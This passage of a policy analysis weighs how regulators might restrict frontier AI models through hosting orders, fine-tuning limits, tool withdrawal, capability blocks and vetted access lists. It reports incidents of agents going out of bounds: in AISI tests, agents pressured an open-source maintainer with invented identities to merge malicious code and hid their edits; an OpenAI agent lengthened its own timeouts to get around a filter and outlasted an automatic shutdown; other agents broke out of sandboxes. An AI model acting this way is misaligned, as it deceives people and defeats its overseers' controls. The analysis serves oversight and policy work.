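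The July attack illustrated the resilience argument for open models, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models with the strongest hacking skills, and that nobody drawing up such a list can anticipate who will be attacked next. It concludes that most governments and companies may have no realistic near-term option but to build their defences on open models. The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as claiming that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Delangue has an interest in the matter because his company hosts open models. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls the claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

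Defenders of open weights also argue that publishing one more model adds little harm if criminals can already download one that does nearly the same thing. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer believe anyone can confine such capabilities to well-meaning users. On this view, restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos no longer matter.

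The reply depends partly on whether "nearly the same thing" is true, and it was not true of the strongest models this summer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Publishing a model at the level of GLM-5.2 would have added little harm, while publishing Mythos would have added much more.

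Measuring each release only against the one before also misses how small increases add up. Suppose every new open model makes attackers 10% more effective than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, yet after seven releases attackers are almost twice as effective (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). A regulator should compare a release with what people could do at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the best open model already available.

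The strongest consideration may be that blocking a harmless release is a reversible mistake, while allowing a harmful one is not. If a regulator blocks a harmless release, researchers and small firms go without the model for some months, and the developer can publish it afterwards. This favours a delay when the evidence is unclear, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban, because the marginal harm of a release falls as other models catch up.

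### How much time the order buys

Measurements of the lag between closed models and comparable open ones give a first estimate.

| Who measured | What | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, models since January 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
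| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The most recent figure comes from *Open-weight models*, a running collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack, it matched one released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

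Single tests can make the lag look shorter than it does in the table. In Anthropic's trials, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code, in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which had appeared about four months earlier. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks miss. If that is right, the lag in real use is longer than the table suggests. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

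If a developer wanted to publish the weights of a model at the closed frontier, a hosting order would keep models with its level of hacking skill off download sites for roughly four to seven months. That period starts when the model appears, so if a regulator takes two months to decide, two to five months remain.

An order to keep a model hosted achieves less against a developer that already publishes its weights, because people can turn to the next open model. If Zhipu had been ordered to keep GLM-5.2 hosted in June 2026, people could still have downloaded V4-Pro. AISI rated V4-Pro about level with Opus 4.5 on short tasks, one generation behind Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matched. Moonshot had also announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. If Kimi K3 proved as capable as GLM-5.2, the order would have delayed open access to that level of capability by a month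 or two. A US or British regulator also couldn't have expected much compliance, because Zhipu is in China, where the leading open-weight developers now are.

A delay of several months is useful if defenders act during it. AISI calls the lag a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The repairs must also reach users. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. A regulator that orders a delay should therefore have a list of what defenders will do during it, and should schedule a review of the order after about the length of the lag.

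### Resellers and services that pass on access

Hosting lets a developer monitor accounts, but one account may serve many people. Anthropic traced an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. A reseller was running the account as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The applicant was one of these customers and finished in about an hour. Closing the account would have cut off all the customers without identifying any of them.

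Reselling access to models is a large business. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese press article, describes relay services that draw on pools of accounts and sell access at 5 to 30% of the official price. One of them, b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, accepts anonymous payment and has more than two million users. In one audit, models bought through relays scored up to 47% worse than the official versions, and nearly 46% of the checks on a model's identity failed.

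Relays also supply data for distillation, since they can save and sell the conversations they carry. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought such transcripts. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Both American companies have now changed their terms. According to Huxiu, intermediaries that OpenAI approves under its 20 November 2026 rule on direct access must keep safeguards equal to OpenAI's, investigate and act on suspected violations, and refuse users whom OpenAI or another service has banned. Refusing banned users would be hard to do with anonymous accounts, so b.ai would have to change or give up OpenAI's models.

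Anthropic's changes take effect on 12 November. One bans reselling subscriptions through outside proxies and misrepresenting who the end users are, according to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the other bars customers in regions the company doesn't support, and any organisation with its headquarters, legal seat, majority owners or controllers there. Anthropic calls this a clarification of its existing policy.

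The new rules are contract terms, so they work best on companies that want to keep their contracts. Sellers who open accounts with stolen cards were already breaking the old terms. A relay could also use OpenAI's exemption for apps by posing as a writing assistant that answers any request. AI developers have commercial reasons to act too, as Huxiu notes, because cheap relays take their revenue. That gives them a stronger motive to enforce the rules against discounters than against a large reseller that pays full price.

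A developer can enforce a ban on majority owners only if it knows who they are, and MiniMax's shell company was set up to hide this. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale and ban accounts that fail to give it. A regulator that relies on hosted access could similarly require approved intermediaries to be able to name the person behind any request, and to show this on a sample that the regulator picks.

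## Withdrawing fine-tuning, tools and individual capabilities

A developer that hosts its model can remove one part of the service and leave the rest running. A regulator might order it to stop offering fine-tuning, switch off tools, or block a particular capability such as writing software exploits. Most customers would hardly notice any of these changes, but the few who depend on the removed part could lose their whole product.

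### What fine-tuning is for, and why it worries regulators

To fine-tune a hosted model, a customer uploads examples of the answers it wants. The developer trains the model a little further on them and gives the customer a private version to call through the API. An insurer might do this to get every claim summary in its own format and vocabulary.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even if the customer doesn't intend it to. The developer also ran its pre-release tests before this training, so the results are out of date for the tuned version.

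Fine-tuning a model does not change its classifiers, which are separate systems. A customer who has trained away the model's refusals still has to get past the classifiers, if the developer runs them on tuned versions too. A single setting left Anthropic's contractor chats without bioweapon classifiers for almost a year, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the classifiers are running on tuned versions before it considers anything stronger.

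### Full withdrawal and the milder conditions

A regulator can restrict fine-tuning without closing it altogether, by allowing it only for approved customers, requiring the developer to screen the training examples, or requiring a safety test of each tuned model before the customer may use it.

Suppose customers make 10,000 tuned models a month, and 20 of them have badly weakened safeguards, 5 on purpose and 15 by accident. Vetting customers might keep out 4 of the 5 who did it on purpose, but it would not prevent the 15 accidents, because honest firms cause those. A test that catches 80% of the weakened models would find 16 of the 20, whatever the customer intended. If the test also wrongly fails 2% of the sound models, it would flag about 200 of those, so someone would have to review about 216 models, of which only about one in 13 has a real problem.

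| Condition | Weak point | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | Customers may move to open models, which nobody monitors | Every customer with a tuned product |
| Approved customers only | Honest customers still weaken safeguards by accident | Small firms and newcomers without a track record |
| Screened training data | Misses whatever the screeners don't recognise as harmful | The developer, and customers with sensitive data |
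| Test of each tuned model | Misses weaknesses outside the test questions | The developer, and customers who wait for a result |

Testing looks like the best default, since it measures what the regulator cares about. Screening helps mainly by reducing the number of bad models that reach the test. Full withdrawal makes sense for a few months when a developer has to build such a test.

### What OpenAI offers now

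OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning anyway. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, that will happen on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last new training job. A customer that relies on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore lose both that model and the ability to fine-tune a newer one within about a week of each other, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

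Tessl links the decision to better general models, which reduce the need for tuning. Some customers disagree. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one says he tunes GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters and has found that written instructions and documents the model can look up don't give a character a consistent personality.

An order withdrawing fine-tuning would now cost OpenAI almost nothing, so it would be useless as a sanction against that company. It would still have some effect as a precaution, because existing tuned models keep answering requests after new training stops. The order would have to specify whether those models may continue, perhaps only if each passes a test within a set time. It should also name the cloud companies that sell the same model, because customers could otherwise tune it through them.

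Some customers will switch to open models, which they can fine-tune without a developer screening the data. For tasks that open models already do well, withdrawing hosted fine-tuning mostly moves the work out of sight. Withdrawal protects most where the hosted model is clearly more capable than open ones. In hacking skills, that lead is currently a matter of months.

### Tools the developer runs and tools customers attach

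A language model only produces text, so every tool depends on other software to carry out what the model writes. When a chat service browses the web, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the developer's software fetches the page and returns its text to the model. Code execution works the same way, with the code running on the developer's servers. An agent that answers email or books travel also needs logins to the user's accounts, which the developer's software stores and uses for the agent.

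The developer can switch any of this off. The model may still write a request for a web page, but no software will fetch the page.

Customers can build the same arrangement on their own computers, using a program that sends the model a description of the situation, reads the reply and acts on it. Developers could withdraw the special format they offer to make these replies more reliable. But the program could then ask in ordinary words which of five warehouse actions to take next, tell the model to answer with a number, and carry out the matching action. To the developer, this would look like a short answer to a multiple-choice question.

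An order to withdraw tool access therefore ends the developer's own browsing, code execution and agents on the day it takes effect, but it has much less effect on tools that customers attach themselves. Those customers lose a convenience and their agents become somewhat clumsier, but anyone with a competent programmer can keep using their tools.

Coding assistants fall between the two. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer one that can run commands on the customer's own machine. Either company can withdraw its own program, but other companies make similar programs that connect to the same models through the API.

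Customers who attach their own tools could have duties of their own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, the services that host models, the companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems each of them controls. This makes technical sense because only the warehouse company can stop its program from carrying out action three. The proposal would also benefit OpenAI, which would share responsibility with its customers. A regulator could accept the principle and still hold the developer responsible for what the developer can see, such as an account whose requests look like an attack in progress.

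### AISI's 122 test runs

In July 2026, AISI found out what a model can do with an internet connection that its developer doesn't control. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to reach a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, mainly so that they could download the tools they needed, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

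AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent real people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that several attempts failed only because a person was paying attention.

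AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI's general system monitoring detected it, and nobody had built monitoring to follow the evaluation while it ran.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These rates are a poor guide to other settings. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, but some agents did so even with correct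 instructions. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

An order to withdraw every tool Anthropic runs would not have changed these agents' internet access, because the connection belonged to AISI. AISI was like a customer who attaches its own tools, except that it also had permission to switch off the classifiers.

A ban on internet access would have stopped all 19 actions but left the agents without the tools they needed. AISI is now building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and will require a reason each time it grants access. A list of permitted websites might not be enough, since GitHub is both a common source of tools and the place where the agent posted its code. The controls would also have to distinguish downloading files from posting them.

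A model's internet connection can also be open by mistake. OpenAI reports that on 29 July the testing firm Irregular told it about tests in which the instructions said OpenAI's models were offline, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the public internet. One fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. Anthropic's models had encountered the same kind of fault at the same firm. An order should require someone to check the connection itself, because the written instructions may be wrong.

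### OpenAI's pause on tool use

In September 2026, OpenAI withdrew tools from its own strongest models in response to a training exercise on 20 September. An agent had to find obscure information in an offline collection of documents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent began probing the network after its searches failed. A filter blocked its direct request to a public chatbot. The agent lengthened its timeout settings, found another way through, tested the chatbot with a simple question about France and then sent it 18 requests for help. An automatic shutdown failed to end the run, and staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours after an alert.

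OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.) OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause and judged for itself whether they were met. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to attack its own system again to look for others.

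It is unclear whether "with tool-use" limits all three activities or only the last. If it limits only the last, OpenAI stopped all training of these models, but if it limits all three, OpenAI stopped only the training that involved tools. The company could clarify this for its staff with a message, but a developer under a binding order would have a strong incentive to choose the narrower restriction. The order should list each activity separately and state whether the tool condition applies to it.

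OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October after an 11-day pause, the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. This suggests that the pause covered OpenAI's own work and that customers kept their tools throughout. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

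During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in the widely used compression tool Brotli, and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. Agents used these to break out of their isolated environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported finding no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed this too, but the two organisations haven't verified the fix.

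A narrower restriction replaced the pause. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models in training may still use browsers, other computer programs and code environments, but without a live internet connection. OpenAI built an offline store of saved web pages for them to practise browsing. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that frontier training still ran without live internet access and that the company monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

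OpenAI could resume quickly because it had found a restriction it could accept. Withdrawing every tool would make it impossible to train agents, while withdrawing the live internet makes training somewhat less realistic. A regulator could apply the same distinction to customer-facing services, for example by letting an assistant run code on the developer's servers with no outside connection. A student could still check a calculation, but a business whose agent places orders with suppliers would lose its product.

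OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget notes that the company didn't say what those safeguards would be. A company may leave that open when it restricts itself, but a developer restricted by an order would need to know what it has to show. Otherwise the restriction could last indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should.

The main alternative to withdrawing a tool is to monitor it closely. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though this varies widely by kind of work. For a service that spends $50 million a year running agents, monitoring would cost about $10 million a year. If a regulator lets the developer choose between monitoring and withdrawal, the developer will probably withdraw a tool that earns less than it costs to monitor. The 20% figure gives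 a rough estimate of that cost.

### Blocking a capability and falling back to a weaker model

A developer can also leave all the tools on and block one kind of work. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for approved defenders. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when classifiers detect potentially harmful hacking, they block Fable 5 from answering. Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

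The fallback makes a block much less disruptive. A programmer whose harmless request trips the classifier gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal, which may be all they need. An attacker also gets the fallback's answer, so the block prevents only the harm that Fable 5 could enable and Opus 4.8 could not. Capability blocks therefore prevent the most harm where the strong model is far ahead of the fallback, but legitimate specialists also lose the most in those areas.

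Blocks fail when someone finds a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock work that was probably harmless anyway, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. At the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and considered every reported one minor. Anthropic was grading its own product, but a regulator who withdraws a capability needs somebody other than the developer to do the grading, because a minor jailbreak calls for a repair while a universal one means that the withdrawal has failed.

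### Where to set the margin

Some dangerous and harmless requests look alike to the classifier that decides which to block. For example, an attacker and a defender may both ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model.

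Suppose a model receives a million code-related requests a day, 100 of them harmful. These figures are invented, but any classifier has the same kind of trade-off.

| Margin | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 1,000 | (starting point) |
| Medium | 3 | 10,000 | about 1,300 |
| Wide | 1 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

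Moving from narrow to medium stops seven more harmful requests but also blocks 9,000 more harmless ones. Moving from medium to wide stops only two more harmful requests and blocks another 40,000 harmless ones. If each wrongful block costs someone $5 of working time, the first step is worth taking when a harmful request causes more than about $6,400 in expected damage, and the second when it causes more than $100,000.

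So the right margin depends on the danger. For help with a biological weapon, where one success might kill thousands of people, a wide margin is worth the legitimate requests it blocks. For ordinary hacking help that other tools also give, it probably isn't. A regulator that orders "stronger classifiers" without naming a type of harm is likely to get a wide margin everywhere, because the developer answers to the regulator for the harmful requests it misses, while wrongly blocked requests hurt its customers.

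The fallback also changes these figures. If Opus 4.8 handles nine in ten of the harmless requests as well as Fable 5 would have, the wide margin leaves 5,000 people a day worse off, not 50,000.

Before the US government lifted its June controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks one reported way around the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but it also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of the share of all harmful requests that get through. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month before the launch, praised the model but thought the safeguards triggered too easily.

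To judge a safety margin, the regulator needs to know how often harmful requests get through and how often legitimate ones are blocked. Developers have more reason to measure the first. An order could require the developer to have outside reviewers read a random sample of blocked requests each month and report how many were legitimate.

### Hidden limits

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5 also launched with a restriction users couldn't see, which weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Researchers found the passage within hours and protested. Within about a day of the launch, the company apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

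A narrowing order should require the developer to notify users when a limit affects their answers, as Anthropic already did for hacking and biology. Without notice, a legitimate user may rely on a poor answer, and outsiders cannot count the false alarms. The drawback is that an attacker who sees every block learns which wording to avoid.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening the answers it gave to others who tried to do the same. Orders can create the same problem, because a developer that has to withdraw a capability from customers normally keeps it for itself. If the capability is useful for building better models, the order gives the developer an advantage over the customers it is supposed to protect. The regulator can avoid this by extending the order to the developer's own use, though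 for a skill like AI research that would come close to stopping the company's work.

### Limits on request rate and on long runs

Some restrictions leave every capability in place but limit how much customers can use them. Developers already have systems for this because they ration computing power. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and then charged for it separately. The same system can enforce a limit that customers can't pay to exceed, which a safety restriction would require.

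Rate limits work best against misuse that needs volume. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude, each account sent about 850 requests a day. With a limit of 100 a day, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500, which would have cost more and been easier to spot. The limit would not stop someone who needs only a few good answers, and it would prevent an honest firm from having the model read 5,000 contracts overnight.

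Closing accounts after a set number of blocked requests would hinder persistent attackers, but a classifier with a wide margin would also cause harmless users to lose their accounts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, closing an account after five attempts cuts an attacker's odds from 64% over 50 attempts to under 10%. But if the classifier blocks 5% of harmless requests, a programmer who sends 100 a day would be blocked about five times and lose the account within a day. Under the invented figures above, only about one blocked request in 500 was harmful. The developer would have to count only the most serious kind of block, or have a person review the account before closing it.

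Long autonomous runs need a separate limit because the danger grows with persistence. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the model it built for long tasks often kept looking for a way around it. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks push agents towards breaking the rules. This is a reason to limit failed attempts as well as time, so that an agent has to ask a person for help after, say, ten failures at the same step.

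The developer can enforce such a limit directly on agents that run on its own servers. When a customer's own program calls the model, the developer sees separate requests and has to guess which belong to the same run. The customer can also restart the program with a summary of what the last run learned.

Agents can also get around a limit. The agent in OpenAI's September incident lengthened its own timeout settings, and the agents in AISI's tests picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them. A run limit should therefore be enforced by a system the agent can't change, and a new run should start without the previous run's files and accounts unless a person has checked them.

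## Limiting who may use a model, and how many

Rate limits and capability blocks apply to every customer. A regulator can also leave the model unchanged and limit how many people, or which kinds of people, may use it. It can do this in four ways, which are easy to confuse because each leaves fewer people with access.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | Existing users | What the developer has to know |
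|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total users | At most 1 million people | Some lose access, unless the cap comes before the launch | Which accounts belong to the same person |
| Cap on new users | At most 50,000 sign-ups a month | Keep access | Which sign-ups are really new people |
| List of approved users | Only security firms that the developer has checked | Lose access unless approved | Who each applicant is and why they want the model |
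| Exclusion of a class | Nobody under 18, or nobody in a certain country | Keep access unless they belong to the class | One fact about every user |

When a cap on total users is lower than the number a service already has, someone has to choose who keeps access. If the order leaves that choice to the developer, that company will probably keep the customers who pay the most. A regulator that wants schools and hospitals to keep their access has to write that into the order.

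A cap on new users doesn't stop misuse by people who already have accounts. It can also shrink a service when the regulator only meant to slow its growth. If a service with 10 million users loses 2% of its users each month and may add only 50,000 a month, it will have about 8.4 million after a year. The regulator can avoid this by letting the developer replace users who leave.

Excluding one class of users leaves most people with access, but the developer has to check everyone to find those it must exclude. If the limit excludes minors and a tenth of 10 million users are under 18, nine million adults have to prove their age. Anthropic faced the same problem with foreign nationals in June 2026. Location is easier to check, but users can fake it, as the bird flu researcher did with rented American servers.

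Membership in a class is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Suppose 5% of the 10 million users live in one country, and they attempt serious misuse at twice the average rate. Excluding the country removes 499,990 people who would have done no harm and 10 of the 100 misusers, or fewer if some of them rent foreign servers. An age limit makes more sense because its main purpose is to protect the people it excludes, such as from a chatbot that encourages a teenager's delusions.

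### A cap compared with vetting

The table uses the earlier base case, in which 100 of 10 million users are misusers, each has a 2% chance of success, and each success does $3 million of damage. It compares a cap with vetted access, which limits use to people or organisations that the developer has identified and approved.

| Invented scenario | Users | Misusers | Expected successes | Expected extra harm |
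|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 million | 100 | 2 | $6 million |
| Cap that shuts out misusers in proportion | 1 million | 10 | 0.2 | $0.6 million |
| Cap that half of the misusers get around | 1 million | 50 | 1 | $3 million |
| Vetting that removes 95% of misusers | 1 million | 5 | 0.1 | $0.3 million |
| The same vetting, with safeguards switched off | 1 million | 5 | 5 | $15 million |

If half of the misusers get around the cap, misuse falls by half and nine in ten users lose access to the model. The share of misusers among the remaining users then rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000. After vetting, the share is one in 200,000.

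The vetted service has as many users as the capped one, so its advantage comes entirely from which people it excludes. But nearly all of the nine million people it excludes are harmless, since only 95 of them, or about one in 95,000, would have attempted misuse.

Checking a million people at $20 each also costs $20 million. It prevents 1.9 successes, so the checks pay for themselves only if a success does more than about $10.5 million of damage. This leaves out what the nine million people lose. On these figures, vetting isn't worth it for an ordinary chat service, but it could be for a model that can break into a power company.

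Vetted users often get weaker safeguards, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 partners do. The last row shows that if those safeguards stop nobody, a million vetted users produce more successful misuses than 10 million unvetted ones. Vetted access with weak safeguards therefore needs a short list. If one vetted user in 200,000 is a misuser, the expected number of successful misuses reaches 2, the same as in the base case, once the list holds 400,000 people.

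The 95% figure is invented, and the true figure depends on what the developer checks. Proof of identity mostly works by deterring misuse, since the developer could identify a misuser to the police. A check of purpose, such as an employer's confirmation or a record of past security work, turns away more misusers but also many independent researchers. Neither check helps if a thief takes over an approved account, so the developer also has to ask how well applicants protect their access.

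### Heavy use by a few accounts

Under a cap on users, a student who asks two questions a week and a company that runs a thousand agents each count as one user. On a service where 10 million people each send ten requests a day, the roughly 3,500 accounts that Alibaba used to copy Claude would make up 0.035% of users but, at their peak, about 3% of traffic. They would take up only 0.35% of a cap of 1 million users.

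The count can also be wrong in the other direction, because a reseller can put many people behind one account.

A regulator worried about volume should therefore limit it. It could cap the computing power that any one customer may buy, treating accounts with the same owner or payment details as one customer. It could also cap how much of a restricted feature the developer sells in total. An auditor can check that total against billing records without knowing who the users are.

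### Project Glasswing

The best-known vetted list began as Anthropic's own decision. In April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and it wanted to give defenders a head start.

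The organisations qualified mainly because of the software they maintain. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations, which build or maintain critical software, could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. The partners agreed to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

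*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations could join once they met Anthropic's security requirements, which would bring the total to around 200. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical. That averages about 200 per partner in two months, which suggests the programme was useful, although the figure doesn't show how many flaws were fixed.

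The security requirements matter more as the list of organisations grows. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of having its access stolen, the chance that at least one does is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. To bring the chance for 200 organisations back to 39%, Anthropic would have to cut each one's risk to 0.25%. Even while the list was short, contractors outside it obtained an API key and used Mythos Preview.

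Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving when a trustworthy customer uses it. AISI would pass any developer's vetting, yet Mythos 5 went out of bounds on the live internet during AISI's tests.

Anthropic has kept access to Mythos limited through several versions. *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes earlier notices that describe Mythos 5 as available to a small group of vetted partners, with a goal of wider access, and Mythos 5.1 as still limited to a small set of organisations.

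### Tiers for cyber defenders

A developer can create tiers of access by selling one model with different safeguards to different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ordinary users can still use most of the model's capabilities, and the developer has to vet only the customers who want the dangerous ones.

OpenAI limited access to the hacking capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it said in September 2026 was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. For users between these two groups, OpenAI's launch announcement described a programme called Daybreak, through which it planned to expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards.

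Tiered access is only as safe as the screening of applicants, and developers have a commercial reason to loosen that screening over time. A regulator that accepts tiers in place of a narrower order should ask the developer to report how many people applied, how many it admitted to each tier, and how many it later removed. A developer that admits 99% of applicants and removes nobody is probably doing little to screen them.

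### Objections to approved lists

The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic. Approved companies can repair their products sooner and learn to work with a model that their competitors can't buy. Anthropic's case for choosing them is that billions of people depend on their software, so one repair by Apple or Microsoft protects all of its customers. That is a good reason to include companies that make operating systems, but a weaker one for including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that were left out. A regulator could reduce the approved companies' advantage by admitting any firm that meets a published standard.

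Defenders who are not on the list have a more urgent complaint, since any of them could be attacked next, as Hugging Face was. Suppliers could use Mythos to repair the software that a small hospital runs, but they won't check the hospital's own settings, passwords and old machines. A developer could keep an emergency route that gives an organisation under attack temporary access within hours, under close monitoring.

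Every outside partner that Anthropic named in April is headquartered in the United States. The June expansion partly met the objection from allied countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, reposting a TechCrunch report, says that the new organisations came from more than 15 countries, including Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Later that month the US government barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic then restored Mythos 5, with the government's approval, for a set of US organisations. A foreign hospital or bank that relies on such a list risks losing its place for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

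Vetting also reduces people's privacy. An individual may have to hand over a passport and details of an employer, and some security researchers use pseudonyms because criminals or governments threaten them. Glasswing largely avoids this problem by approving organisations, which are then responsible for their staff, but people who work alone cannot get access that way. When individuals need to prove something, a separate company could check their documents and tell the developer only whether they passed. Requiring no checks for ordinary use further limits the loss of privacy.

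The hardest objection is that if a government approves customers one by one, it can reward its friends and punish its critics, and an excluded company may never learn why. The best reply is that developers already choose their customers and owe no explanation to those they refuse. This is a good reason to have rules for choosing customers, but it doesn't justify letting a minister choose them. The regulator could set the criteria, and the developer could apply them and give reasons for each refusal, with appeals to an independent body. The government would still influence the criteria, but they would be public.

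### BaFin's cap on new customers at N26

AI regulators have little experience with user caps, but bank supervisors have imposed them. The closest precedent is the cap that BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, placed on new customers at N26, an online bank in Berlin. BaFin announced in *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) that from that autumn the bank could take on at most 50,000 new customers a month across all the countries where it operated.

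| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | BaFin orders N26 to clear backlogs in its monitoring and identify some customers again |
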